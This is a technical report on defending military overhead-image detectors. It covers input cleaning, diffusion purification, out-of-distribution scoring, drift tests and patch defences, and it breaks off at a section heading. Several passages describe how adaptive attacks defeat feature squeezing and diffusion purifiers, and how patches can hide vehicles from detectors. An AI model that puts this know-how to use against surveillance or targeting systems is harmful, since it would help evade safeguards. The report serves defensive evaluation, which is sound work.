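Bit-depth reduction rounds colour values to fewer levels. Three bits give eight levels, about 36 apart on the usual 0 to 255 scale. Rounding often removes a change of 8, but near a rounding boundary it enlarges the change to a full step of about 36. It can also remove real contrast. A grey car with a brightness of 124 on a road of 112 becomes invisible because both values round to 109.

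Smoothing replaces each pixel with the average or median of the pixels around it. The median is the middle value, so using it removes isolated odd pixels while keeping large edges fairly sharp.

A median filter can also erase the target. At 0.5 metres per pixel, a car measuring 4.5 by 1.8 metres covers about 36 pixels (9 by 4). For a uniformly bright car on a uniformly dark road, a pixel stays bright only if car pixels fill more than half of the filter's window.

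| Median filter window | Car pixels left out of 36 |
|---|---|
| 3 by 3 | 32 |
| 5 by 5 | 24 |
| 7 by 7 | 12 |
| 9 by 9 | 0 |

A window of 9 by 9 has 81 pixels, and the car can fill at most 36 of them, so road pixels are always the majority and the filter erases the car. The same filter would leave the outline of a 20 by 20 pixel patch almost whole, though it would blur the pattern inside. At 0.1 metres per pixel, which a drone might achieve, the car measures 45 by 18 pixels and loses only its corners. A filter that is harmless on drone frames can therefore make a satellite detector miss cars. Developers should choose the filter size separately for each ground sample distance, based on the smallest object the detector has to find.

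Random resizing changes the image's dimensions slightly each time and may add a border of random width. This shifts the pixels, so a pattern designed for one exact alignment may stop working. Attackers usually respond by designing the pattern to work on average across many random sizes. Lin and colleagues designed attacks to withstand random rescaling, compression, noise and blur, though they did not test random resizing as a defence. These attacks made the undefended model choose the wrong product on 37 of 60 mock web-shop pages. They still worked on 31 after the researchers halved the attacked images' width and height, compressed them and enlarged them again.

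### Using cleaning as an alarm

Cleaning can also reveal an attack without replacing the original image. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu et al., 2017) proposed running the model on both the original and simplified, or "squeezed", copies. The outputs should be similar for a normal image but differ for an attacked one, because squeezing disrupts the attack.

In an invented example, a classifier gives a tile probabilities of 0.05 for tank, 0.10 for truck and 0.85 for empty ground. After bit-depth reduction, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.78, and the absolute differences from the original add up to 0.14. After median smoothing, they are 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, and the differences add up to 1.50. The check takes the larger sum as its score and flags the tile if the score exceeds a threshold, say 1.0. Using both copies helps because bit-depth reduction mainly removes small changes to many pixels,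 while smoothing removes large changes to a few.

A harmless tile can produce an equally high score. If smoothing erases a real car, the model's answer changes from car to empty ground, and the check raises a false alarm. For overhead images, the smoothed copy is therefore useful only if the filter is small enough to keep the target.

The original results were strong against attackers who did not know about the check. According to *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), Xu and colleagues reported 99.74% detection accuracy on a test set that was half harmless and half attacked. Squeezing alone also let the model classify 84–100% of attacked images correctly. For a stronger attack, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported detection accuracy of 98.80% on handwritten digits but only 87.50% on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in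 ten classes.

These figures did not hold against attackers who knew about the defence. *Adversarial Example Defenses* describes images designed to receive the same wrong label with and without squeezing, which kept the difference below the threshold. A year later, *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that strengthening existing attacks was enough to bypass the check, with little visible distortion. Xu and colleagues had limited their claims to attackers unaware of the defence. Feature squeezing may still catch a reused or careless attack, but a low score does not rule out an attack by someone who has studied the defence.

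Both the original tests and these attacks concerned classifiers. With an object detector, the check would have to compare bounding boxes, for instance by counting those that appear or vanish after squeezing. A vanished box could mean that an attack had added a false object or that squeezing had erased a real car, while a new box could reveal an object that an attack had hidden. Squeezing is therefore one of the few checks that need little computation and could respond to both kinds of attack.

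### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one to clean attacked images and named the method DiffPure. First, it mixes the attacked image *x* with random noise *ε*:

*x*′ = √*α* · *x* + √(1 − *α*) · *ε*

A smaller *α* means more noise. At *α* = 0.9, each pixel value is multiplied by about 0.95, and the added noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier receives the result. The noise is intended to mask the attack, and the diffusion model is intended to restore only what belongs in a natural image.

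Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images generally become more alike as noise increases, and never less alike. They also derived a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean original, and part of that limit grows with the noise. The noise must therefore be strong enough to remove the attack without destroying the object. *DiffAttack* (2023) confirmed this trade-off on CIFAR-10, where more noise lowered accuracy on clean images and very little noise left the defence easy to attack.

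The first robustness figures were too high because the attacks used to test the purifier were too weak. An attacker normally calculates how each pixel affects the model's answer. With DiffPure, this calculation has to run back through every denoising step, which can take an impractical amount of memory, so earlier tests approximated it. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, simulated the process with fewer denoising steps and calculated the effects directly. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 fell from 74.38% to 46.84%, and that of a related purifier, GDMP, fell from 75.59% to 24.06%.

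*ADBM* (2024) used a more thorough attack and measured 45.83% for DiffPure, against the 71.29% originally reported. With 512 test images, the sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The small difference from Lee and Kim's main result could therefore be chance, but the fall from 71% is far too large for that.

Newer attacks have produced even lower figures. In a small experiment on 64 correctly classified images, *Keep It Real* (2025) estimated worst-case accuracy at 14.1%, or nine images, after 100 rounds of attack. *TARO* (2026) tested two standard forms of diffusion purification against DiffBreak, an attack that uses gradual changes instead of fine grain. Both fell to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Gradual changes resemble natural shading, so a denoiser is unlikely to remove them. In satellite images, they could resemble damp soil or thin cloud. *TARO* also proposes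 a new purifier that held up much better in the same test, but DiffPure also looked strong in its first evaluation.

The low figures fit a growing suspicion that purification does not really remove the attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness, because the attacker cannot predict which noise the defence will draw. Once the attack accounts for the noise drawn, the purifier does little to clean the image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) likewise found that purifiers mostly suppress or redirect a disturbance and rarely restore the original response. The same paper explains that JPEG and smoothing are easier to attack because they change the image so little that an attacker can design the pattern almost as if there were no cleaning, whereas a diffusion model changes even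 a clean image considerably.

### The methods compared on one task

The web-shop experiment by Lin and colleagues compares simple cleaning and diffusion purification more directly, because it tests both on the same pages. The model had to choose the right product from five photographs. Without cleaning, it chose correctly on about 93% of the pages that had not been attacked. The attacker could change the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which was visible but left the product recognisable.

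| Cleaning method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, attacker unaware | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Three bits per colour | 90.0% | 36.7% | Not tested |
| Added random noise | 89.6% | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, one noise level | 89.0% | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| Diffusion, two noise levels | 90.0% | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion, two levels with more noise | 87.7% | 89.2% | 80.8% |

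Clean accuracy was measured on 200 pages and robust accuracy on 60, which is why the last method could score higher under attack than on clean pages. Diffusion purification clearly beat the simple methods, and an informed attacker removed most of the protection JPEG provided. The 80.8% deserves caution because Lin and colleagues treat their adaptive results as upper limits that a better attack might lower.

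The more elaborate purifiers gained little from trying to match their noise to the attack. One applied stronger noise where the model's attention was greatest, but removing this feature made no clear difference. Another estimated a suitable noise level for each image and reached 56.7% against the unaware attacker, while a fixed level with the same clean accuracy reached 75.0%. The estimate hardly changed when the researchers added a gradual disturbance, so the purifier used too little noise. A designer can therefore start with one fixed level and add anything more complicated only if there is evidence that it helps.

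Resolution had a much larger effect on clean images. Many diffusion models accept only 256 by 256 pixels, and shrinking the text photographs to that size lowered accuracy by 35.7 percentage points. Processing them in overlapping pieces at full resolution lowered it by 4.0 points. Shrinking a 640 by 640 satellite tile in the same way would reduce the 9 by 4 pixel car to about 4 by 1. Small vehicles therefore need full-resolution processing, though it is not guaranteed to preserve them.

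Lin and colleagues also found that purifying only the product photographs reduced accuracy as much as purifying the entire page, so the damage was concentrated in the part of the image that mattered. Purifying a satellite tile could likewise make vehicles unrecognisable while most of the ground looked unchanged. A developer should therefore measure detection of the smallest vehicles before and after cleaning, because average image quality would not reveal the loss.

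Processing time also limits where purification can be used. Each pass over a 960 by 540 page took 1.05 seconds on a high-end processor, and the method combined four passes. At that rate, a satellite image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels, which covers 25 square kilometres at 0.5 metres per pixel, would take about 13 minutes. The purifier's original 200-step version would need almost ten hours. Neither version could keep up with live video on one processor, so an operator could purify only selected frames.

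The shopping test was also unusually favourable because the product pictures came from ImageNet, the large collection of ordinary photographs on which the diffusion model had been trained. A military purifier would need training on overhead images from the relevant sensors. Even then, it might redraw an unfamiliar missile launcher as a similar-looking truck, and an OOD check on the cleaned tile would not flag it. The OOD check should therefore score the original tile, and the analyst should be able to see both tiles side by side.

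## Scoring how unfamiliar a frame or tile is

An OOD check has to turn each original tile into a single number, its score. Most methods reuse the model that already processes the imagery, taking either its final output or its features, the list of numbers a network computes just before the output. Other methods train a separate model. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar image, although many papers reverse the sign.

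### Scores from the classifier's output

A classifier with *K* classes first computes one number per class, called a logit and written *z*₁ to *z*_K. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

*p*_k = exp(*z*_k) / Σ_j exp(*z*_j)

The maximum softmax probability score is 1 − max *p*_k, so it rises as the classifier's confidence falls. It needs only a trained classifier and some familiar images for setting the threshold. It typically fails when the classifier is overconfident about an unfamiliar image. The probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1 even when the image shows none of them, so the classifier may assign a 98% probability of "truck" to a new missile launcher.

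The energy score uses the logits directly:

*E* = −log Σ_k exp(*z*_k)

Suppose one tile has logits of 9, 2 and 1, and another has 4, −3 and −4. The gaps between the logits are the same, so softmax gives both tiles a 99.9% probability for the first class. Their energies are −9.0 and −4.0, which marks the second tile as less familiar. Energy reflects the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards, and it needs no extra data. It fails when an unfamiliar object strongly resembles a known class, such as when the launcher's cab and wheels produce as large a truck logit as a real truck would.

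Several related scores make small changes to this method. MaxLogit uses only the largest logit. ReAct caps unusually large features before computing the logits, and ASH removes many of the smaller ones. Both can lower the classifier's accuracy on familiar images, so a developer should compute the score on a modified copy of the features and take the classifier's prediction from the original features.

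### Distances between features

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features *f* lie from the average features *μ*_c of the nearest known class:

*D* = min_c √((*f* − *μ*_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*_c))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 4. An image three units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 3, but an image three units from the average in the second has a distance of 0.75, because that feature often varies that much.

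The method needs labelled images of every class, and enough of them to estimate the matrix, which has 131,328 separate entries for 512 features. It also assumes that each class forms a single oval cluster. If tanks in summer and tanks in winter form two clusters, their average lies in the empty space between them, and an unfamiliar image that lands there gets a low score.

The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from the new image to the *k*-th closest image in the reference set. It makes no assumption about the shape of the reference images' distribution. In an invented example, each tile has only two features, and the reference set contains three tiles of trucks and three of tanks.

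| Stored tile | Features | Distance to new tile P at (2, 2) | Distance to new tile Q at (4, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck 1 | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| Truck 2 | (1, 2) | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| Truck 3 | (2, 1) | 1.00 | 3.61 |
| Tank 1 | (6, 5) | 5.00 | 2.24 |
| Tank 2 | (6, 6) | 5.66 | 2.83 |
| Tank 3 | (7, 5) | 5.83 | 3.16 |

With *k* = 2, tile P scores 1.00 and tile Q scores 2.83. For comparison, the developer measures the distance from each stored tile to its own second-nearest neighbour. None of these distances exceeds 1.41, so a threshold of 1.5 passes P and flags Q.

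If *k* is too small, one stray stored image can make an unfamiliar tile look familiar. If someone had stored a stray tile at (4, 5), a check with *k* = 1 would give Q a score of 1.00 and pass it. With *k* = 2, the score would be 2.24 and Q would still be flagged. A large *k* can give misleading scores when a class has few stored images. With *k* = 5 and the original six tiles, P scores 5.66 and Q only 3.61, so the truck-like tile P looks less familiar than Q, which resembles nothing in the set. This is a risk for rare military equipment, for which a force may have only a handful of images.

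The score needs no class labels and little storage. The features of 100,000 images, at 512 numbers each, take up about 200 megabytes. The score typically fails when a new object's features fall among the stored ones. For example, if the new object is a launcher on a truck chassis, the check passes it at every sensible threshold.

### Reconstruction error

A generative model can provide a score without labels. The developer trains it only on familiar images, has it reconstruct each new image *x* as *x̂*, and uses the difference *d*(*x*, *x̂*) as the score. The model should reconstruct familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The difference can be the mean squared error between pixels or LPIPS, a learned measure that is closer to human perception.

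The reconstruction error also depends on how complex the image is. A model that has never seen snow can reconstruct a smooth snowfield with less error than a familiar city full of small roofs, so the score can rank the city as less familiar.

Older methods use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and expands it again. Newer ones use the diffusion models also used to clean images. They add noise to the image, remove it and measure what has changed. Because the noise is random, the score varies between runs, and the check has to average several. Le Bellier and Audebert, in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, propose ODEED, a method without this randomness. It uses a deterministic equation to turn the image into a noisy version, then runs the same equation backwards. With a perfect model, a familiar image would come back exactly as it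 was.

The models were trained on pre-flood satellite images of Germany and Louisiana, then tested on whether their scores could pick out post-flood images, images with visible flooding, and images from the other region. ODEED clearly beat the other methods on the flood tasks, which are harder because most of the landscape stays the same. However, LPIPS worked for telling pre-flood images from post-flood ones, while squared error worked for finding the flooded areas. A military developer would not know in advance which kind of change to expect, and so would not know which measure to use.

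An easier test on clouds shows why a complicated score should be compared with a simple one. The familiar images had no cloud, and the unfamiliar ones had more than 10% cloud cover. Average image brightness reached an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the diffusion model. At a 95% true positive rate, though, brightness had a false positive rate of 42%, compared with 29% for the diffusion model. The better score therefore depends on whether the user cares about the overall ranking or about catching nearly every cloudy image.

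### Dirichlet prior networks and vision-language models

A Dirichlet prior network replaces the usual class probabilities with a positive number *α*_k for each class. Their sum *α*₀ measures how much evidence the network has found, and the probability of a class is *α*_k/*α*₀. One possible OOD score is *K*/*α*₀. With three classes, three images might give these results:

| Image | *α* values | Class probabilities | *K*/*α*₀ |
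|---|---|---|---|
| Clear tank | 40, 1, 1 | 95%, 2%, 2% | 0.07 |
| Blurred but known vehicle | 14, 14, 14 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.07 |
| Unfamiliar object | 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |

An ordinary classifier could not separate the last two images, because it gives both the same probabilities. However, the network usually needs unfamiliar images during training to learn when to output little evidence. A low *α*₀ is not guaranteed for kinds of unfamiliar image that it was not trained on. Le Bellier and Audebert describe earlier work that used such networks to detect new classes, sensors and regions in satellite imagery, and a later adaptation that found burned areas.

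Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions and place both in one feature space. The developer writes a short phrase for each known class, such as "a satellite image of a tank", and measures the similarity *s*_k between the image and each phrase. A typical score, of the kind that Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, study, is:

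*S* = 1 − max_k [exp(*s*_k/*τ*) / Σ_j exp(*s*_j/*τ*)]

The constant *τ* controls how much small differences in similarity affect the score. The method can work without any training images of the known classes, which makes it attractive for rare equipment. But it fails when few of the captions the model learned from mention the equipment or describe images from above. A launcher that isn't among the listed classes may also still match the phrase for a truck.

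In the OpenEarthSensing benchmark, Xiang and colleagues used GeoRSCLIP, a vision-language model trained on remote sensing images. Methods that adjusted only the text phrases improved less than methods that also adjusted part of the image-processing network, so adapting such a model to overhead imagery seems to require more than better wording. Even with both adjustments, it remained difficult to tell new classes from known ones when conditions changed.

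### Testing a window of images

A batch test compares a group of recent images, called a window, with the reference set. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test does this for one feature at a time. For every possible value *v*, it takes the share of reference images at or below *v* and the share of window images at or below *v*. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max_v |*F*_reference(*v*) − *F*_window(*v*)|

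Suppose a feature has values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five reference images and 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 in a window of five. The share of values at or below 3 is 60% in the reference images and zero in the window, so *D* is 0.6. Two samples of five from the same source would produce a gap at least this large about 36% of the time. Batch tests improve with larger windows because chance produces large gaps less often. With 50 images on each side, it would produce a gap of this size less than once in a million times.

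Testing each of a network's hundreds of features creates hundreds of chances for a false alarm. A common correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of features. With 512 features, an overall rate of 5% becomes about 0.01% per feature, so small windows may no longer be enough to detect a moderate shift.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity function *k*, which is 1 for identical images and approaches zero for very different ones:

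MMD² = average *k* within the reference set + average *k* within the window − 2 × average *k* between them

If the averages are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the result is 0.7. If the window came from the same source as the reference set, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be near zero. To check whether a result is unusually high, the software shuffles the images between the two groups many times and recalculates it each time. MMD can detect changes in how features combine, which separate KS tests on each feature miss, but the result depends on how the developer sets the similarity function.

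Both tests normally assume that the images in a window are independent, but video frames and neighbouring tiles are not. If the reference set covers a whole country and the window holds 64 views of one village, the two groups differ, so the test can raise an alarm even though every view is familiar. A developer can reduce this problem by spacing the frames out, but at one frame every ten seconds, a window of 64 takes more than ten minutes to fill. Satellite tiles arrive together, so the developer can instead fill the window with tiles drawn at random from across a large image.

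### Single images and windows on the same aerial data

Almansour and Tonguz compared both approaches on aerial scenes. The hardest case was the smallest network, ResNet-18, on the UC Merced collection, where accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4%. For this case, they ran six single-image scores from the PyTorch-OOD software library.

| Score | AUROC | FPR95 | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
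| Maximum softmax probability | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.25 |
| MaxLogit | 0.726 | 0.834 | 0.15 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.773 | 0.854 | 3.71 |
| NCI (uses features) | 0.726 | 0.880 | 0.67 |
| ReAct | 0.732 | 0.839 | 0.69 |
| ASH | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.99 |

Almansour and Tonguz do not say which class is positive for FPR95, but the result is poor either way. At the threshold that gives a 95% true-positive rate, a check would either flag at least 83% of the familiar images or let through at least 83% of the shifted ones. The Mahalanobis distance has the best AUROC but the second-worst FPR95, so a buyer's choice of method could depend on which metric they looked at.

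The scores may still be useful despite these low values. ResNet-18 classified about five out of six shifted images correctly, and a confidence score that stays low for those images is arguably working as intended. To settle this, a tester would have to measure how well each score separates correct answers from wrong ones, which the experiment did not do.

Almansour and Tonguz tried four tests from each of two other libraries, Alibi-Detect and NannyML, on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows helped some tests much more than others. The Cramér-von Mises test, which adds up the gaps that the KS test looks for instead of taking only the largest, found most shifts with just 16 images. The Hellinger distance, which compares histograms, found few shifts until the windows were larger. The ranking of the tests also changed with the network and the dataset, so a military developer would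 need further trials before adopting one.

The window tests generally took longer to compute than the single-image scores, even without counting the time needed to fill the window. The KS test ran faster in Alibi-Detect than in NannyML. The MMD test was faster still because it ran on a server graphics processor, the Nvidia Tesla T4. A small drone may not have such a processor available. The timings also exclude the time the network takes to compute the features.

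The detection rate counts only shifted windows, so a test that always raised an alarm would score 100%. The advantage over single-image scores is therefore not yet proven. With 64-frame windows of live video at 30 frames per second, even a test that kept to a 5% error rate would raise a false alarm about every 43 seconds, often enough to be a nuisance.

### DataEval

DataEval, an open-source Python library funded by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, includes several of these methods. The US company ARiA develops it for the same testing programme as Kitware's robustness toolkit. DataEval can score single images using nearest neighbours or an autoencoder's reconstruction error. For windows of images, it offers the KS, Cramér-von Mises and MMD tests, partly derived from Alibi-Detect's code, and a test for changes in the classifier's uncertainty.

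Before any scoring starts, the library can also find duplicate images and outliers in a dataset, identify thinly covered areas of feature space and check whether a class appears mostly under one condition, such as a single season. It can also relate flags to the metadata. This could show, for example, that most flagged tiles were taken at a low sun angle, which is more informative than the scores alone.

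DataEval's users have to supply the reference images that define what counts as familiar, and usually a network that turns images into features. A poor choice of either will undermine the result. Pentagon funding doesn't show that the methods work on classified imagery.

### Learning from unlabelled images of the new conditions

A force that has collected images in a new area can use them before anyone has labelled them. TARDIS, the method introduced in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, extracts features from the training images and these unlabelled images, then sorts all the images into clusters. It treats an unlabelled image as familiar if its cluster contains enough training images (10% in the global trial), and as unfamiliar otherwise. It then uses these provisional labels to train a small classifier that scores later images.

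Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS on land-cover and disaster images, where its average AUROC was 0.95 for detecting new classes and 0.98 for detecting covariate shifts. On the same two tasks, maximum softmax probability scored 0.90 and 0.92, energy 0.89 and 0.91, and the Mahalanobis distance 0.85 and 0.88.

But the individual results in the same paper average only about 0.88 for new classes and 0.95 for covariate shifts. At 0.88, TARDIS would be worse than plain softmax at finding new classes. The summary may use a different network layer, but the main text does not explain the discrepancy. The individual results also range from 1.00 for sea and lake images to 0.56 for highways, which is hardly better than chance.

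TARDIS also used information that the other scores lacked. In the main tests, all its unlabelled images came from the shifted data, so it already had examples of the change it was supposed to detect. That may be realistic for a surveillance drone that patrols one area for months, but not for detecting a new launcher that appears once.

The global trial gives a better idea of how TARDIS would work in practice. Ekim and colleagues used a model that outlines farm fields, 500 of its training images and 1,200 unlabelled satellite patches from around the world. TARDIS mostly marked deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, which makes sense for a model trained on farmland. They estimate that scoring all of mainland Africa at 0.003 seconds per patch would take less than four hours, excluding the time to compute the features. Their pixels were ten metres wide. With 50-centimetre pixels, the same area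 would contain 400 times as many patches and take about two months on one processor. A defence user could use this method to map the regions where a detector needs more training data, but would have to limit the map to areas of interest.

### Swapping the known and unknown vehicles

The evidence closest to military use comes from radar. Synthetic aperture radar forms images from reflected radio waves, so it works at night and through cloud, but the images are grainy and different vehicles can look alike. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, tested OOD scores on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten vehicle types. (They are not the Lee and Kim who tested diffusion purification.)

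They trained a classifier on some of the vehicles and treated the rest as unknown. Then they changed which vehicles were missing from training.

| Vehicles missing from training | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60, BTR-70 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| BMP-2, BTR-70, D7, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
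| BTR-60, BTR-70, D7, T-62, T-72, ZIL-131, ZSU-23 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

The second row swaps the known and unknown vehicles from the first. The number of training images was about the same, 448 and 473, yet the Mahalanobis distance went from very good to slightly worse than chance. An AUROC of 0.45 means the unknown vehicles tended to be scored as more familiar than the known ones. In the fourth row, the Mahalanobis distance failed again while the nearest-neighbour score did very well, so a developer who tested only one would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the task.

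Lee and Kim do not isolate the cause of the swap's effect. One plausible explanation is that the first classifier had to separate five fairly similar armoured vehicles and so learned fine details, which made a bulldozer (the D7) and a lorry (the ZIL-131) stand out as unfamiliar. The swapped classifier had the easier task of distinguishing a bulldozer from a tank or a lorry, and may not have learned the details that distinguish one armoured carrier from another.

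Their own method subtracts the features of stored images from those of the new image and scores the differences, called residuals. Two images of the same vehicle should leave a small residual, and subtraction may also cancel background clutter that they share. Using residuals raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 0.45 to 0.63 in the swapped test but lowered it from 0.91 to 0.87 in the original test. This made its performance more even across the two tests, but still not reliable. Residuals mostly lowered the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score.

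With the first set of missing vehicles, cutting the training images from 1,784 to 90 also lowered the AUROC, from 0.93 to 0.80 for the Mahalanobis distance and from 0.95 to 0.60 for the nearest-neighbour score.

A high AUROC did not guarantee a useful alarm either. Lee and Kim set each class's threshold at the highest score among its training images. With all 1,784 training images, the Mahalanobis distance then flagged only 9% of the unknown vehicles, despite its AUROC of 0.93. With 180 images, it flagged every unknown vehicle but also 98% of the known ones.

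MSTAR is still much easier than a battlefield. Each image is a cut-out showing a single vehicle, and the radar's viewing angle hardly changed between training (14 to 16 degrees) and testing (17 degrees). If the scores vary this much under controlled conditions, a buyer should not be persuaded by a single good result on new equipment.

### Why the same score does well in one study and badly in another

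Each score's AUROC varies so much that published rankings are hard to use. The land-cover row below gives averages over many tests. The flood and radar rows give the lowest and highest single results, excluding Lee and Kim's residual versions.

| Test images | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aerial scenes from another collection | 0.72 | – | 0.77 | – |
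| Land cover and disasters | 0.90–0.92 | 0.89–0.91 | 0.85–0.88 | – |
| Floods and new regions | 0.41–0.70 | 0.50–0.85 | – | 0.52–0.94 |
| Radar images of vehicles | – | – | 0.45–0.93 | 0.60–0.95 |

The Mahalanobis distance ranked best of six methods in Almansour and Tonguz's tests and worst of six in the TARDIS comparison, partly because the kinds of shift differed. Almansour and Tonguz changed the source of the images but kept the classes the same, while the TARDIS comparison also included missing classes. In the flood tests, Le Bellier and Audebert applied the softmax, energy and nearest-neighbour scores to a network that labels each pixel as road, building or background, and such a network can still assign high confidence to a roof when water surrounds the house.

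The choice of features also matters. Ekim and colleagues found that the same highway images were easy or nearly impossible to recognise as new, depending on which layer's features they used. If a developer tries ten layers and reports the best result, that figure will overstate how well the detector handles a shift nobody has seen yet.

Averages hide the cases that matter most to a defence user. A check that scores 1.00 on nine new vehicle types and 0.50 on the tenth averages 0.95 but is useless against the tenth. Developers who run the leave-one-out test on their own vehicle types should therefore try several scoring methods and report the worst result next to the average.

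### The objection that classifiers answer the wrong question

The radar results support a more basic objection to scores built on a classifier. A classifier is trained to pick the known class an image most resembles, while an OOD check has to decide whether the image belongs to any known class. Uncertainty about the first question is not evidence about the second. A classifier may give tank and truck similar scores when a known tank is half hidden under trees, although the scene is familiar, and it may assign a launcher of a type absent from its training data to a known class with high confidence.

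Using features instead of probabilities only partly solves the problem. Training does not push a network to keep information that does not help separate the known classes. If tracks and wheels are enough to distinguish tanks from trucks, the features may leave out whatever sits on the chassis. The launcher and the truck then have nearly the same features, and no formula applied to those features can recover the difference. More images of the same tanks and trucks would not help much, since the features could still leave out the launcher's load.

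Several of these scores reached an AUROC above 0.9 on radar vehicles, so the features do carry useful information about unknown classes. But a developer cannot tell beforehand which unknown vehicles the features will separate, and the swapped test shows that a reasonable guess can fail badly.

Another approach is to model the images themselves, as reconstruction methods do. These methods don't depend on class labels, so nothing in their training favours ignoring a launcher's load. But they can confuse unfamiliar images with complicated ones, and a small launcher contributes very little to the total reconstruction error of a large tile.

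Dirichlet prior networks are trained on unfamiliar examples to score unfamiliarity directly. TARDIS does something similar with provisional labels. The scores are reliable mainly for the kinds of unfamiliar image that the developer managed to collect, and an adversary's newest equipment is the least likely to be among them.

The most practical reply is that a classifier's uncertainty is relevant to failure detection, where the aim is only to judge whether the model is likely to be wrong. This works well for snow or blur, which can make a known vehicle hard to recognise, but not for the launcher, which the model confidently misclassifies. It therefore makes sense to use the classifier's confidence to flag doubtful known vehicles and another score, preferably from a network trained on a broader range of images, to look for new ones.

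### Objects that never receive a box

In object detection, an OOD check usually scores only the detector's final boxes. A typical detector proposes around 1,000 boxes per image and discards all but the most confident before the check runs, so the check may never score an unknown object.

Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, measured how often a detector draws no box in ground-level photographs of unfamiliar objects. They ran Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on images from the standard benchmark for OOD object detection, using a version that other researchers had trained on driving scenes. The detector drew no box in 59% of one set of unfamiliar images. The published AUROC and FPR95 figures for that set therefore describe only the other 41%, and a method's figures do not get worse when it ignores an unknown object.

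Another fault in the benchmark was that it counted every box in the unfamiliar images as an error, on the assumption that those images contained no known objects. Some of them contained people and dining tables, which were known classes, so a correct box around a person counted as an error, just as mistaking a camel for a car did.

Montoya and colleagues removed these overlaps by hand and sorted the unknown objects by their similarity to the known ones. They then measured recall, the share of unknown objects that the system both located and recognised as unknown. Recall was about 14% for the most similar objects. For the least similar, it was about 3% with scores based on the detector's output and 9% with scores based on its features. AUROC and FPR95 differed little between similar and dissimilar objects.

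This reverses the usual pattern for classifiers, which have the most trouble recognising a class as new when it is close to the known ones. A detector trained on horses will often draw a box around a zebra, which the OOD score may then flag, although the detector also mistakes such objects for known ones more often. It is more likely to ignore an object that resembles none of its classes. By analogy, a new launcher on a truck chassis would probably get a box with the wrong label, while an unusual piece of radar equipment might get no box. The percentages may not carry over to satellite tiles, where objects are much smaller and nobody has labelled most of the unknown ones.

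Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would give the check more boxes to score, but it would also keep more boxes around rocks and shadows. The check could use a lower threshold than the analyst's screen, so that the extra boxes appear only if their OOD score is high. The choice of detector also limits which scores are available. Montoya and colleagues could not apply feature-based scores to YOLOv8, a popular fast detector, because it has no separate set of features for each box.

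Some detectors learn an "unknown" class, which makes them more likely to draw boxes around objects outside their known classes. Training does not always require labelled examples of such objects, because it can treat unlabelled regions that look like objects as provisional unknowns. These detectors may still draw no box around an object unlike anything in the training images.

A successful hiding attack produces the same gap with a vehicle that the detector would normally find. If the attack has only lowered the detector's confidence, a box may reappear at a lower threshold. If it has suppressed every box around the vehicle, a check that searches regions of pixels may still find the patch, which remains in the image.

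## Finding and masking adversarial patches

A check that looks for the patch itself has to search small areas. At a ground sample distance of 0.3 metres, a patch one metre square covers about 11 pixels, while a tile of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144. Suppose a check scores each pixel from 0 to 1 for how unusual it looks, and ordinary ground averages 0.10. If all 11 patch pixels score 1, the tile's average rises from 0.10000 to 0.10004, less than a few extra shadows would change it. In a window of 4 by 4 pixels around the patch, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.72. OOD scores built on a network's features are not simple averages and may react more strongly, but this is not guaranteed.

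Because a tile contains so many small windows, even a low error rate would produce too many false alarms for an analyst to check. Most patch defences instead cover suspicious areas and run the detector on the result, so a false mark hides some pixels but doesn't take up an analyst's time. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on tampered training data for military object detectors, found only one recent method, TRACE, that detects patches without also trying to remove them.

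### How the defences find a patch

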